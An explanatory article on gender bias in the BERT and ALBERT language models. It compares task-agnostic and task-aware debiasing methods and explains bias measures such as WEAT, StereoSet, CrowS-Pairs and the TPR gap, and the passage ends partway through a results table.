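# Removing gender bias from BERT and ALBERT: task-agnostic and task-aware methods compared

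## What is gender bias in a model like BERT, and when can it be removed?

BERT and ALBERT are language models that turn text into lists of numbers, which other software can use to sort, search or label the text. Google researchers led the work on both, in 2018 and 2019, and trained them on books and English Wikipedia. The models learned grammar and word meaning from this text, along with patterns in how women and men are described. "Gender bias" can mean that a model ties words that ought to be neutral, such as *nurse* or *surgeon*, to one gender, or that a program built on the model works less well for one gender than for the other. Debiasing is any procedure meant to reduce either kind of bias, whether or not it succeeds.

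### How the models work

Pretraining is the first, general training of a language model on unlabelled text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the model on 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000) and picked 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker, replaced 10% with a random token and left 10% unchanged. They didn't use the marker every time because it never appears once the model is in ordinary use. A model trained this way is called a masked language model.

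During training, a model might have to fill in the blank in "The surgeon said ___ would operate in the morning." If the training text has *he* in such places more often than *she*, the model makes fewer errors by giving *he* the higher probability, so training shifts its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) in that direction. The model can learn the stereotype without anyone deliberately adding it, because the training procedure treats it like any other regularity in the text, including grammar.

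The model first represents each token as a fixed vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller version. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from all the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, in proportions the model computes from the vectors themselves. The final vector for *surgeon* is therefore different in a sentence about a woman than in a sentence about a man. Such a vector is called a context-dependent representation. It makes debiasing harder than in older systems, which had one vector per word, because there is no single vector for *surgeon* to correct.

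ALBERT has the same basic design as BERT but far fewer weights. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, made all layers share one set of weights and shortened the fixed vectors at the start to 128 numbers. The large version has 18 million weights, compared with 334 million for BERT's. Because the layers share weights, any repair that changes the weights of one layer changes every layer.

A model that fills gaps in sentences is of little use by itself. To turn it into a classifier, for example, a developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. Every input to BERT begins with a special token whose final vector, *C*, summarises the whole text. The developer adds an output layer that computes softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where *W* is a table of new weights with one row per label and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training then adjusts the new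 layer and all the old weights together. With 28 labels, the new layer on BERT-base has 28 × 768 = 21,504 weights, compared with about 110 million from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their fine-tuning results within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rented hardware for machine learning.

Companies still use encoders, models like BERT that represent text rather than generate it, for search, classification and finding names in text because they cost little to run, according to *Bekko Embedding* (2026). *Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports that BERT-base alone had 90 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025.

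### Stereotypes in the model, unequal treatment in the output

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) had BERT and ALBERT complete sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college". The models' answers differed with the gender of the name, and *art* and *music* were consistently gendered subjects. Scholars class such bias as a representational harm, in which a system shows a group in a poorer light or fails to acknowledge that the group exists. This differs from an allocational harm, in which a system hands out jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly.

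Research on bias in language software has often conflated stereotyping with allocational harm. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers and found 30 that gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four that offered a way to measure or reduce it. Some 16% named both stereotyping and a downstream unfairness, usually in résumé filtering, and many of these cited the downstream effect as justification without measuring it. Blodgett and colleagues hold that stereotyping is harmful in its own right, so work on it needs no justification from downstream effects. The choice between debiasing methods largely depends on an empirical question that their finding leaves open, which is how much a stereotype in the pretrained model contributes to unequal treatment in the output.

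In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short biographies from the web, each of a person in one of 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. A woman surgeon's biography, for example, might still describe her training and specialism and use "she" and "her" throughout. One classifier correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. This difference of 16.5 percentage points is the TPR gap, where TPR (true positive rate) is the share of true cases recognised. They then removed first names and swapped the pronouns and titles for those of the other gender. After the swap, the classifier labelled as surgeons some of the women it had missed, most often by labelling them professors or physicians.

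A recruiter who used this classifier to search for surgeons would find a smaller share of women than the already small share in the test data. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in that data but 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier finds, calculated as (0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71).

That classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, rather than BERT, and its input was only a record of which words occur in the biography. It had no pretraining, so its gap can only have come from the labelled biographies. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, later ran the same task with BERT's vectors as the input, leaving BERT's weights unchanged. The root-mean-square gap across occupations, which gives large gaps extra weight, was 0.184 with BERT and 0.203 with the word record. The gap is about the same size with and without a pretrained model,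 which is a good reason to doubt that cleaning the pretrained model can be enough. Pretraining may still contribute, since two classifiers can have similar gaps for different reasons.

The example also has two limits, shared by most of the evidence on debiasing BERT and ALBERT. The first is that De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns and used only two categories, which they concede erases people who fit neither. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) points out that models mirror the misgendering and erasure of non-binary people, which measuring the gap between men and women does not capture. The second limit is that the biographies are all in English, which marks gender mainly in pronouns and a fairly small number of nouns. In Spanish or German, articles, adjectives and job titles change as well, so a method based on a list of English word pairs may not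 work in those languages. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023), which compares several methods on BERT and ALBERT, states both limits for its own results.

### Where a repair can go

Between the text of Wikipedia and the label on the surgeon's biography, a developer can step in at five places.

Developers can first address gender bias in the pretraining text. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of sentences with the attribute words, those that indicate gender, swapped. For example, a sentence about a surgeon who washed *his* hands gets a copy about a surgeon who washed *her* hands, and the model trains on both. Developers can also change the pretrained weights directly. Context-Debias, a method by Kaneko and Bollegala, retrains them so that the vectors of target words (words like *surgeon* that should be neutral) are orthogonal to the vectors of attribute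 words like *he* and *she*. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during further training, doesn't use a word list. Webster and colleagues proposed it, hypothesizing that it would disrupt the attention mechanism, which reinforces associations between words.

Some methods correct the model's output vectors without retraining the model. Sent-Debias, by Liang and colleagues, estimates the directions along which vectors differ when only the gender of a sentence changes, then subtracts each vector's components along those directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), by Ravfogel and colleagues, trains a simple classifier to detect gender, removes the directions it used, and repeats until no new classifier of the same kind can detect gender. Neither method requires occupation labels.

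Once the developer has labelled biographies, they can change the task data by deleting "she" and "her" (scrubbing), or by adding a second copy with "he" and "his" and the same label, *surgeon* (swapping). The remaining option is to change the task objective, the quantity that fine-tuning minimises. In adversarial training, the developer trains a second classifier to predict gender from the biography's vector, and trains the main model to make that prediction fail while still predicting the occupation correctly. Explanation regularisation adds a penalty when the predicted label depends heavily on a listed word, measured by how much the prediction changes when the word is removed.

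### Before the task or during it

Task-agnostic debiasing changes the pretrained model without using data from the task it will later perform. Task-aware debiasing, which many papers call "task-specific" or "downstream", uses the task's data or objective.

The argument for task-agnostic debiasing is that one debiased model can be reused in many applications through ordinary fine-tuning, as He, Xia and colleagues (2022) describe in *MABEL*. Debiasing may take a lot of computation (they list CDA at 36 hours on a bank of TPUs), but one laboratory does it once. If each task is debiased separately, every user has to do the work. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, note that this can involve extra training objectives, a fairness measure suited to the task, annotation of the attribute in question, and the collection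 of people's demographic data. A small team with a few thousand biographies may not have any of these.

Yet Jin and colleagues also expect that debiasing the final classifier will reduce bias the most in most cases. Debiasing BERT beforehand does not change the biographies used for fine-tuning, in which six out of seven surgeons are men. Fine-tuning on them adjusts all of the debiased weights again, which can bring bias back. A task-aware method acts on the decision that a recruiter will see, but it must be repeated for each new task.

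Whether a method is task-agnostic or task-specific depends on how it is applied, though papers tend to put each method in one category. INLP is the clearest case, because its algebra has stayed the same across uses while the source of the gender labels has changed. Ravfogel and colleagues used it on biographies with a gender label for each person, so He and colleagues class it as task-specific. But Ravfogel and colleagues had also run it on ready-made word vectors, without a task. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, then ran it on Wikipedia sentences, which they labelled male, female or neither by checking them against a word list.

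MABEL, the method of He and colleagues, is task-agnostic but resembles task-aware methods because it trains BERT on labelled data. The data are pairs of sentences in which the first entails the second, together with gender-swapped copies. MABEL counts as task-agnostic because the labels belong to a different task from the one the model will serve, though one of He and colleagues' tests is itself an entailment task. Sent-Debias is usually task-agnostic too, but Tokpo and colleagues note that in a classifier it removes gender from the vector of the whole text, which is hard to describe as a repair inside the pretrained model. Jin and colleagues deliberately work between the task-agnostic and task-aware approaches. They debias a model while fine-tuning it on one task, then discard the output layer and reuse the rest for another task.

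Task-agnostic and task-aware methods also don't divide neatly by the labels they need. He and colleagues write that task-specific approaches require data annotated for the sensitive attribute. This is true of adversarial training, which needs the gender of the person in every biography. But scrubbing, swapping and explanation regularisation need only a word list, although Jin and colleagues found explanation regularisation ineffective against gender bias and used it only for other kinds of bias. In the table, the methods down to Sent-Debias are usually task-agnostic and those below INLP are task-aware.

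| Method | Data it needs | What it changes | Assumed place of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | Unlabelled text; pairs of attribute words | Pretraining text, and through it the weights | Lopsided word pairings in the text |
| Dropout | Unlabelled text | Pretrained weights | Links between words that attention reinforces |
| Context-Debias | Unlabelled text; lists of attribute and target words | Pretrained weights | Overlap between the vectors of target and attribute words |
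| MABEL | Entailment pairs; pairs of attribute words | Pretrained weights | Sentence vectors that shift when only gender changes |
| Sent-Debias | Unlabelled text; pairs of attribute words | Output representations | A few directions among the vectors |
| INLP | Texts or words with gender labels, from people or from a word list | Output representations | Every direction from which a linear classifier can tell gender |
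| Scrubbing | Task data; list of attribute words and names | Task data | Explicit gender words in the task's texts |
| Swapping | Task data; pairs of attribute words and names | Task data | The tie between gender words and labels |
| Adversarial training | Task data with a gender label for each example | Task objective | Any trace of gender that a second classifier can find in the representation |
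| Explanation regularisation | Task data; word list | Task objective | Heavy reliance on listed words |

Most of the rows depend on a word list that someone has to write. Tokpo and colleagues considered the list used for the pre-scrubbed version of the biographies very limited and added many more gender words and names. They also warn that Context-Debias may have little effect on words outside its lists, and they suspect this is one reason it can fail to help a classifier whose texts use other words.

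## How is gender bias in these models measured?

Researchers have at least ten ways to measure gender bias in BERT and ALBERT, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Intrinsic measures test the pretrained model itself, while extrinsic measures test its predictions after further training for a task. A model with a low intrinsic score may not have a low extrinsic one, so neither kind of measure can replace the other.

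### Associations between vectors

The oldest intrinsic tests compare vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair one concept with another. WEAT needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y* (say, mathematics and the arts), and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B* (male and female). The association of one target word *w* with gender is

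*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*.

A positive value means that *w* is closer to the male words. The effect size compares the two target sets:

*d* = [mean of *s*(*x*, *A*, *B*) over *X* − mean of *s*(*y*, *A*, *B*) over *Y*] / standard deviation of *s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) over all *w* in *X* and *Y* together.

Suppose *algebra* and *geometry* have associations of 0.06 and 0.04, and *poetry* and *dance* have 0.00 and −0.02. The two means differ by 0.06 and the standard deviation of the four numbers is 0.037, so *d* is about 1.6, which psychologists would call very large. Yet *dance* is the only word that leans female, and its lean is slight. A large *d* shows only that the mathematics words lean more male than the arts words. If all four associations were ten times smaller, *d* would stay the same, because the difference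 in means and the standard deviation would shrink equally. A debiasing method that weakened every gender association by the same proportion would therefore not lower *d*.

To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researcher repeatedly reshuffles the target words into two new sets of equal size. The *p*-value is the share of reshuffles that separate the sets more than the original grouping does.

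May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, adapted WEAT to models that need a sentence as input. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into bland sentences such as "This is Adam." and "Adam is here." and compares the sentence vectors. For BERT, they used the final vector of the special token at the start of the input as the sentence vector.

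Later papers don't all print the same formula for the effect size. Meade and colleagues, whose survey supplies many of the scores used to compare debiasing methods, print a denominator that takes the standard deviation over *A* and *B* instead of *X* and *Y*. In the example, this would be the spread of the gender words' leanings towards mathematics or the arts. Dividing by it doesn't give the effect size that Caliskan and colleagues defined. May and colleagues state in their supplementary materials that they compute the effect size exactly as Caliskan and colleagues did, so the formula above is the right one for SEAT too.

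SEAT has given inconsistent results on BERT. May and colleagues expected the mathematics and arts test to agree with the science and arts test, since both contrast the same kinds of discipline. On the large BERT model, the *p*-value was 0.00001 for the mathematics test and 0.14 for the science test. Meade and colleagues ran six gender tests on BERT-base. In the career and family test, the effect size *d* was 0.931 when the genders were represented by first names and 0.090 when they were represented by words like *man* and *woman*. In the mathematics and arts test, it was 0.937 with names and −0.124 with the general words. A researcher who ran only one version of each test could therefore report either a strong stereotype or none.

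May and colleagues suspect that cosine similarity may measure likeness poorly in such models, or that their bland test sentences are less neutral than they look. Tests may also overestimate bias. *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality* (2024) cites a 2019 finding that WEAT does so in older systems with one vector per word.

### Words and sentences that the model prefers

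Since BERT's pretraining task is to fill in blanks, a researcher can also ask it to fill in a blank and read off the probabilities. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, built the log probability bias score this way:

1. Take a sentence such as "he is a programmer", hide *he*, and record the probability *p*(target) that the model gives to *he*.
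2. Hide *programmer* as well, and record the new probability *p*(prior) of *he*.
3. Compute log(*p*(target) / *p*(prior)).
4. Do the same for *she*, and subtract her score from his.

The second step corrects for the model's general tendency to predict *he*. Suppose BERT gives *he* a probability of 0.50 and *she* 0.10 before "is a programmer", but 0.40 and 0.20 when the occupation is also hidden. The uncorrected comparison is log(0.50 / 0.10) = 1.61. The corrected one is log(0.50 / 0.40) − log(0.10 / 0.20) = 0.92, which leaves out the 0.69 due to the general tendency.

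Kurita and colleagues ran their log probability score and WEAT on BERT with the same five sets of concepts. WEAT gave no significant results, while the log probability score gave one for every set. For male and female against career and family, the effect size was 0.50 with WEAT and 1.13 with the log probability score. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which covers European languages, still includes the score among its tests. SEAT and the log probability score can give conflicting results for the same debiased model.

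The correction may not be complete, however. Kurita and colleagues found that BERT associated 80.0% of a list of positive character traits and 78.9% of a list of negative ones more strongly with *he* than with *she*. If stereotypes about particular traits determined the score, the two lists would probably differ more. More likely, any adjective in that sentence shifts BERT's prediction towards *he*, compared with a sentence that has two blanks.

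StereoSet replaces such fixed sentences with ones that people wrote. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, hired workers in the United States to write a sentence with a blank and three ways to fill it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are *soft* (a stereotype), *determined* (an anti-stereotype) and *fish* (unrelated). A second format asks the model to choose a whole following sentence. The dataset has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion, of which 2,022 are on gender. It yields three scores:

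- The language modelling score, *lms*, is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- The stereotype score, *ss*, is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.
- The idealised score, ICAT, combines them: ICAT = *lms* × min(*ss*, 100 − *ss*) / 50.

Meade and colleagues measured a language score of 84.17 and a gender stereotype score of 60.28 for untreated BERT-base. ICAT uses the smaller of the stereotype score and 100 minus that score, here 39.72, so ICAT = 84.17 × 39.72 / 50 = 66.86. This figure combines a language score from all four topics with a stereotype score from gender items only. Nadeem and colleagues computed both scores on gender items alone, using the fill-in format and the development set, and their scores give BERT-base an ICAT of 63.56.

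The language score is needed because a model that answers at random picks the stereotype half the time and so gets a perfect stereotype score of 50, even though it can't distinguish *soft* from *fish*. Its language score is also 50, which lowers its ICAT to 50 × 50 / 50 = 50, well below BERT's. Partial damage has a similar effect. If coin flips replaced a fifth of BERT's answers, its stereotype score would fall from 60.28 to 58.22, which would look like modest debiasing, but its language score would fall to 77.34 and its ICAT to 64.62.

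A model can still get a higher ICAT score than BERT even if it understands sentences much less well. For example, a model with a language score of 75 and a stereotype score of 55 gets 67.5, slightly more than BERT. The formula sets a trade-off between bias and language ability that a developer may not agree with, so looking at the two scores separately is safer.

Researchers still use StereoSet, sometimes in altered form. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) counts how often the model picks each of the three options and reports one minus the combined score, so lower is better. A model choosing at random would avoid the unrelated option two thirds of the time and score 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. That is equivalent to an ICAT of 67, whereas a random model gets 50 on the original version, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

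Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, used pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One gender pair describes a discovery that nobody would expect from a *female* astrophysicist, or from a *male* one. The scoring leaves the changed words *M* visible, hides each shared word *u* in turn, and adds up the log probabilities:

score(*S*) = sum over all shared words *u* of log *P*(*u*, given *M* and the other shared words).

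The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, and the ideal is again 50. A model may give *John* a higher probability than *Shaniqua* just because *John* is more common in its training text. Nangia and colleagues scored the shared words instead of the changed ones to avoid counting this difference as bias.

Meade and colleagues nevertheless scored the changed words, as StereoSet does, because of doubts about whether the original scores were well calibrated. BERT-base scores about the same either way, at 58.0 in the original paper and 57.25 in theirs. But for ALBERT, the original paper reports 64.9 for the biggest version, ALBERT-xxlarge, which suggests strong stereotyping, while Meade and colleagues report 48.09 for ALBERT-base, which suggests a slight lean against stereotypes. Because both the model size and the scoring changed, it isn't possible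 to tell from these two scores which change caused the difference.

Only 262 of the 1,508 pairs in CrowS-Pairs are about gender, so each one moves the gender score by 0.38 points. If these pairs were a random sample of all the gender stereotypes someone might write down, a score near 50 would have a margin of error of about six points either way. BERT's score of 57.25 is just outside that margin.

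A percentage of this kind also gives weak and strong preferences equal weight. Nangia and colleagues also measured the strength of the preferences across all nine kinds of bias in the dataset, and found that ALBERT had the strongest preferences of their three models.

All of these tests require someone to decide in advance which stereotypes to look for. Webster and colleagues designed DisCo, short for "discovery of correlations", to avoid this. It uses 14 sentence templates, such as "[PERSON] likes to [BLANK]". The researcher fills the first slot with many male and female names, or with nouns such as *the poetess*, and records the model's three most probable words for the second. A chi-squared test checks whether each of these words appears more often for one gender than the other, with a stricter threshold to allow for the large number of tests. The DisCo score is the average number of words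 per template that pass. When Webster and colleagues assigned the names to random groups instead of genders, the score never exceeded 0.1, so higher scores are unlikely to be due to chance.

DisCo can reveal associations that nobody had listed, but it doesn't distinguish harmful associations from harmless ones. Its score has no natural maximum, and Webster and colleagues present it as a descriptive figure.

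### Predictions of a fitted model

To compute the TPR gap for an occupation *y*, researchers subtract the men's rate from the women's:

Gap(*y*) = *P*(predicted *y*, given a woman in *y*) − *P*(predicted *y*, given a man in *y*).

An invented test set has 1,000 surgeons, 850 men and 150 women. The classifier labels 680 of the men and 99 of the women as surgeons. The rates are 680 / 850 = 0.80 for men and 99 / 150 = 0.66 for women, so the gap is −0.14, or 14 percentage points to the women's disadvantage. Overall, the classifier labels 779 surgeons correctly, or 77.9%. This is close to the men's rate because most of the surgeons are men, so a developer who checked only the overall figure would miss the problem. The gap doesn't count other kinds of error, such as male nurses whom the classifier labels as surgeons.

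A dataset with 28 occupations has 28 gaps, and the result depends on how a paper summarises them. Suppose there were only two occupations, one with a gap of 0.14 in men's favour and the other, nursing, with a gap of 0.06 in women's favour. If gaps in women's favour count as positive, the plain average is −0.04, because the two gaps partly cancel. The average size is 0.10, and the root mean square (the square root of the average squared gap) is 0.108.

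De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared the gap in each occupation with its share of women. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for their three kinds of classifier, so women tended to be at the greatest disadvantage in occupations where they were already rare. Webster and colleagues found that this correlation hardly changed from one pretrained model to another, so they instead reported the slope of the line relating the gap to the share of women. The slope for BERT-base is 0.34, which predicts that the gap differs by 0.34 × 0.8 = 0.27, or 27 percentage points, between an occupation with 10% women and one with 90%.

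The biographies behind these figures come from web pages collected between 2014 and 2018. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and set aside a quarter of the biographies for testing. Webster and colleagues later found wrong labels in the data, which they attribute to this automatic collection, and they warn against reading too much into small changes. The occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The test data includes only about 350 rappers, and at most half of them belong to the less common gender, so a few biographies can noticeably change the gap.

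WinoBias and Winogender test coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. One WinoBias sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients." Here *she* is the physician, but a model that relies on stereotypes may choose the secretary. Half of the WinoBias sentences require knowledge of the world, while grammar is enough to resolve the rest. The usual measure of bias is the difference in accuracy between sentences where the right answer fits the stereotype and those where it doesn't.

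Winogender also pairs an occupation with another person and a pronoun. Webster and colleagues measured how readily a model links *she* to each occupation, then correlated this with the percentage of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. The correlation is 0 when these links don't follow the statistics and high when they follow them consistently, even if the model links *she* to some occupations only slightly more readily than to others.

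A dataset can be used with a measure other than the one that shares its name. Nangia and colleagues applied their own sentence-scoring method to WinoBias without training any model for coreference resolution, so WinoBias served as an intrinsic test. BERT scored 56.6 and 60.1 on the two halves of the dataset, and ALBERT scored 71.7 and 68.2.

STS-bias uses a task in which the model rates how similar two sentences are. Webster and colleagues took 276 sentences that begin with "A man" or "A woman" and made pairs such as "A man is walking" and "A nurse is walking". They then replaced *man* with *woman* and recorded how much the rating changed. A model without gender associations would give both pairs the same rating. They report the correlation between this change and the percentage of women in the occupation.

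Bias-NLI, which He and colleagues used to test MABEL, measures bias using natural language inference. The model classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, which is called neutral. "The surgeon bought a coat" neither entails nor contradicts "The woman bought a coat", so the correct answer is neutral. Papers report the average probability the model gives to neutral, called net neutral, and the fraction of pairs for which neutral is its top choice, called fraction neutral. A broken model that always answered neutral would score perfectly on both, just as a random one does on StereoSet's stereotype score, so these figures mean little without the model's accuracy on ordinary inference.

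In research on text classifiers, counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction stay the same when only the gender in the text changes. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of *surgeon* for a biography *x*, and *x*′ is the same biography with the pronouns and names swapped, a natural measure is the average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over the test set. It needs no gender statistics and applies to each person separately, but it misses bias from words that the swap leaves unchanged. If a developer deletes all the names and pronouns, the swap changes nothing and the measure is exactly 0. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted them and still found significant TPR gaps, because other words in a biography also carry information about gender.

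The extrinsic measures also define fairness differently. Webster and colleagues point out that a model with no concept of gender would score 0 on their coreference, STS and DisCo tests. But to identify women's and men's occupations equally well from their biographies, a classifier may need to know that people describe women surgeons and men surgeons differently. A method that erases gender could therefore succeed on the first three tests and fail on the biographies.

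### BERT and ALBERT before any debiasing

Webster and colleagues measured the untreated models on most of these tests. Coreference accuracy is an F1 score, which balances missed answers against wrong ones, and STS accuracy is the correlation with human ratings. Lower scores are better on all the bias measures.

| Measure | ALBERT base | ALBERT large | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
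| Coreference, correlation with share of women | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| STS-bias, correlation with share of women | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Biographies, slope of the TPR gap | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| DisCo with nouns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| DisCo with names | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Coreference accuracy | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| STS accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
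| Biographies accuracy | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The four models differ in accuracy by at most two points on any task, but their bias varies much more. The two ALBERT models have the same coreference accuracy, yet the correlation is 0.28 for the base version and 0.50 for the large one, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would miss the difference in bias.

Not every difference in the table is reliable. Webster and colleagues trained each task model five times from different random starts. For coreference, the standard deviation was 0.08 for both base models and 0.03 for both large ones. The gap between the two ALBERT models is much larger than these deviations, but the gap between BERT's 0.43 and 0.37 is not. For coreference, they also trained only a small network on top of a frozen pretrained model, whereas for STS and the biographies they fine-tuned the whole model. The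 coreference results may therefore better reflect what the models learned in pretraining.

No model is the least biased on every measure. ALBERT-base has the lowest coreference correlation but the steepest slope on the biographies. ALBERT shows somewhat less bias than BERT on DisCo, while BERT shows less on STS and the biographies. Webster and colleagues also tested smaller versions of BERT, down to 29 million weights, and found no steady trend with size.

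BERT and ALBERT differ even less on the intrinsic tests that Meade and colleagues ran on the base models. The average size of the six SEAT effects is 0.620 for BERT and 0.623 for ALBERT, and the StereoSet gender scores are 60.28 and 59.93. ALBERT's ICAT comes to 71.94, five points above BERT's, but almost all of that gap comes from ALBERT's higher language score of 89.77, so it is little evidence that ALBERT is less biased.

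### How far to trust a single score

A model's bias score depends partly on chance, because pretraining starts from random weights and two runs of the same procedure produce slightly different models. Meade and colleagues report that *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?* (Aribandi, Tay and Metzler, 2021) showed that BERT's results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are unstable across such runs. Most debiasing papers start from the one BERT that Google released, so they can't show whether a method would work equally well on another BERT trained the same way.

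Scores also vary by chance when a method involves further training. Meade and colleagues repeated one debiasing procedure with three random seeds, and the standard deviation of the StereoSet gender scores was 1.4 points for ALBERT but only 0.16 for BERT. An improvement of a point or two in a single ALBERT run may therefore be due to chance, although the same improvement can be convincing for BERT.

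The test items are also flawed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) found that benchmarks built from contrasting sentences often leave unclear what they measure and rest on unstated assumptions. Some problems are easy to see in the published examples. One CrowS-Pairs item compares "People from the Middle East" with "People from the Canada", and a model may prefer the first because the second is ungrammatical. In StereoSet's item about girls, *soft* and *determined* aren't opposites, so the model's choice may depend on how common each word is. Nadeem and colleagues concede that an ideal model should perhaps prefer the stereotype in one item, where a chef's food is either *delicious* (the stereotype) or *disgusting*.

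Nangia and colleagues, who created CrowS-Pairs, had new workers check samples of both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The workers accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of those from StereoSet.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that the sentences in CrowS-Pairs are too short and isolated to capture bias that builds up over a longer text. A biography is one such text. Both datasets reflect what workers in the United States regard as a stereotype, so their gender items are a poor guide to stereotypes in other cultures.

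These tests can show that a model is biased, but not that it is free of bias. May and colleagues make this point about SEAT, and Meade and colleagues extend it to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. One reason is that the tests cover only the words someone put into them. Another is that opposite biases can cancel out in an average. A model that always chose the stereotype for half of the items and always rejected it for the other half would have a stereotype score of 50. Nadeem and colleagues found large differences within the gender items. Their combination of BERT-large and two versions of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, had a stereotype score of 77.8 for items about mothers but 52.8 for items about grandfathers.

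## Can gender-swapped text remove the bias before a task is chosen?

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) assumes that a model learns to link surgeons with men from how often its pretraining text does so. Suppose the text has 80 sentences that call a surgeon *he* and 20 that call a surgeon *she*. When the rest of a sentence gives no clue, a masked language model minimizes its error by giving *he* a probability of 0.8. If a developer adds a gender-swapped copy of every sentence, the counts become 100 and 100, and the best probability becomes 0.5. The developer doesn't need to know which occupations carry a stereotype, because the swap balances every word that appears near a pronoun.

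This arithmetic covers only the gender words that someone thought to swap. It also does not show whether a model trained on the balanced text will treat men and women alike in a task.

### Making the swapped text

Webster and colleagues applied CDA to English Wikipedia in four steps:

1. Take a published list of paired gender words, such as *man* and *woman*.
2. Find the sentences that contain a word from the list.
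3. Replace the word with its partner, so that "the man who pioneered the church" becomes "the woman who pioneered the church".
4. Train the model to predict hidden words in the new text, as in ordinary pretraining.

In two-sided CDA, the model trains on both the original and the swapped sentences, and sentences without gender words stay as they are. Webster and colleagues pretrained models from scratch this way, BERT-large for a million steps and ALBERT-large for 125,000 steps with larger batches.

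One-sided CDA continues training an existing model on only the swapped sentences. In the surgeon example, the swapped text has 20 sentences with *he* and 80 with *she*. Training therefore pulls the model from 0.8 towards 0.2, and whether it ends up near 0.5 depends on when the developer stops. Webster and colleagues found that one-sided CDA changed the correlations more than two-sided CDA but sometimes overshot, reversing the original correlation between gender and occupation. They used two-sided CDA for their main results.

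Both versions depend on the word list, and short lists are common. The list that He and colleagues used for MABEL has ten pairs and their plurals. It pairs *her* with *his* but omits *him*, so a program applying it literally would turn "the manager met her" into "the manager met his". Swapping can also produce false or odd sentences. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) includes a training example in which the US treasury secretary Timothy Geithner has become Cynthia Geithner and the word *guy* has become *feminine*.

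The lists treat gender as binary. Webster and colleagues point out that a sentence like "the person who pioneered the church" would require a list with neutral terms. Swapping is even harder in languages that mark gender on more words. *FairDistillation* (2022) cites less successful results for CDA on a German model and gives gender marking as the likely reason.

### CDA against dropout

Webster and colleagues compared CDA with dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step. Engineers normally use dropout to stop a model from memorising its training data. It also keeps the model from relying heavily on any single link between two words, because that link may be missing at any step.

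BERT has separate dropout rates for the attention weights and the other values inside its layers, both 0.10 by default. Webster and colleagues raised them to 0.15 and 0.20 and trained the public BERT-large for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia. This took 3.5 hours, compared with 36 for CDA on the same hardware. The public ALBERT models use no dropout, so they set it to 0.05. For both models, they tried several settings and reported the one with the lowest correlations, which probably makes dropout look slightly better than it would on fresh tests.

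In the table, lower is better for the first five rows and higher is better for the last three.

| Measure | BERT-large, untreated | Dropout | CDA | ALBERT-large, untreated | Dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, correlation with share of women | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
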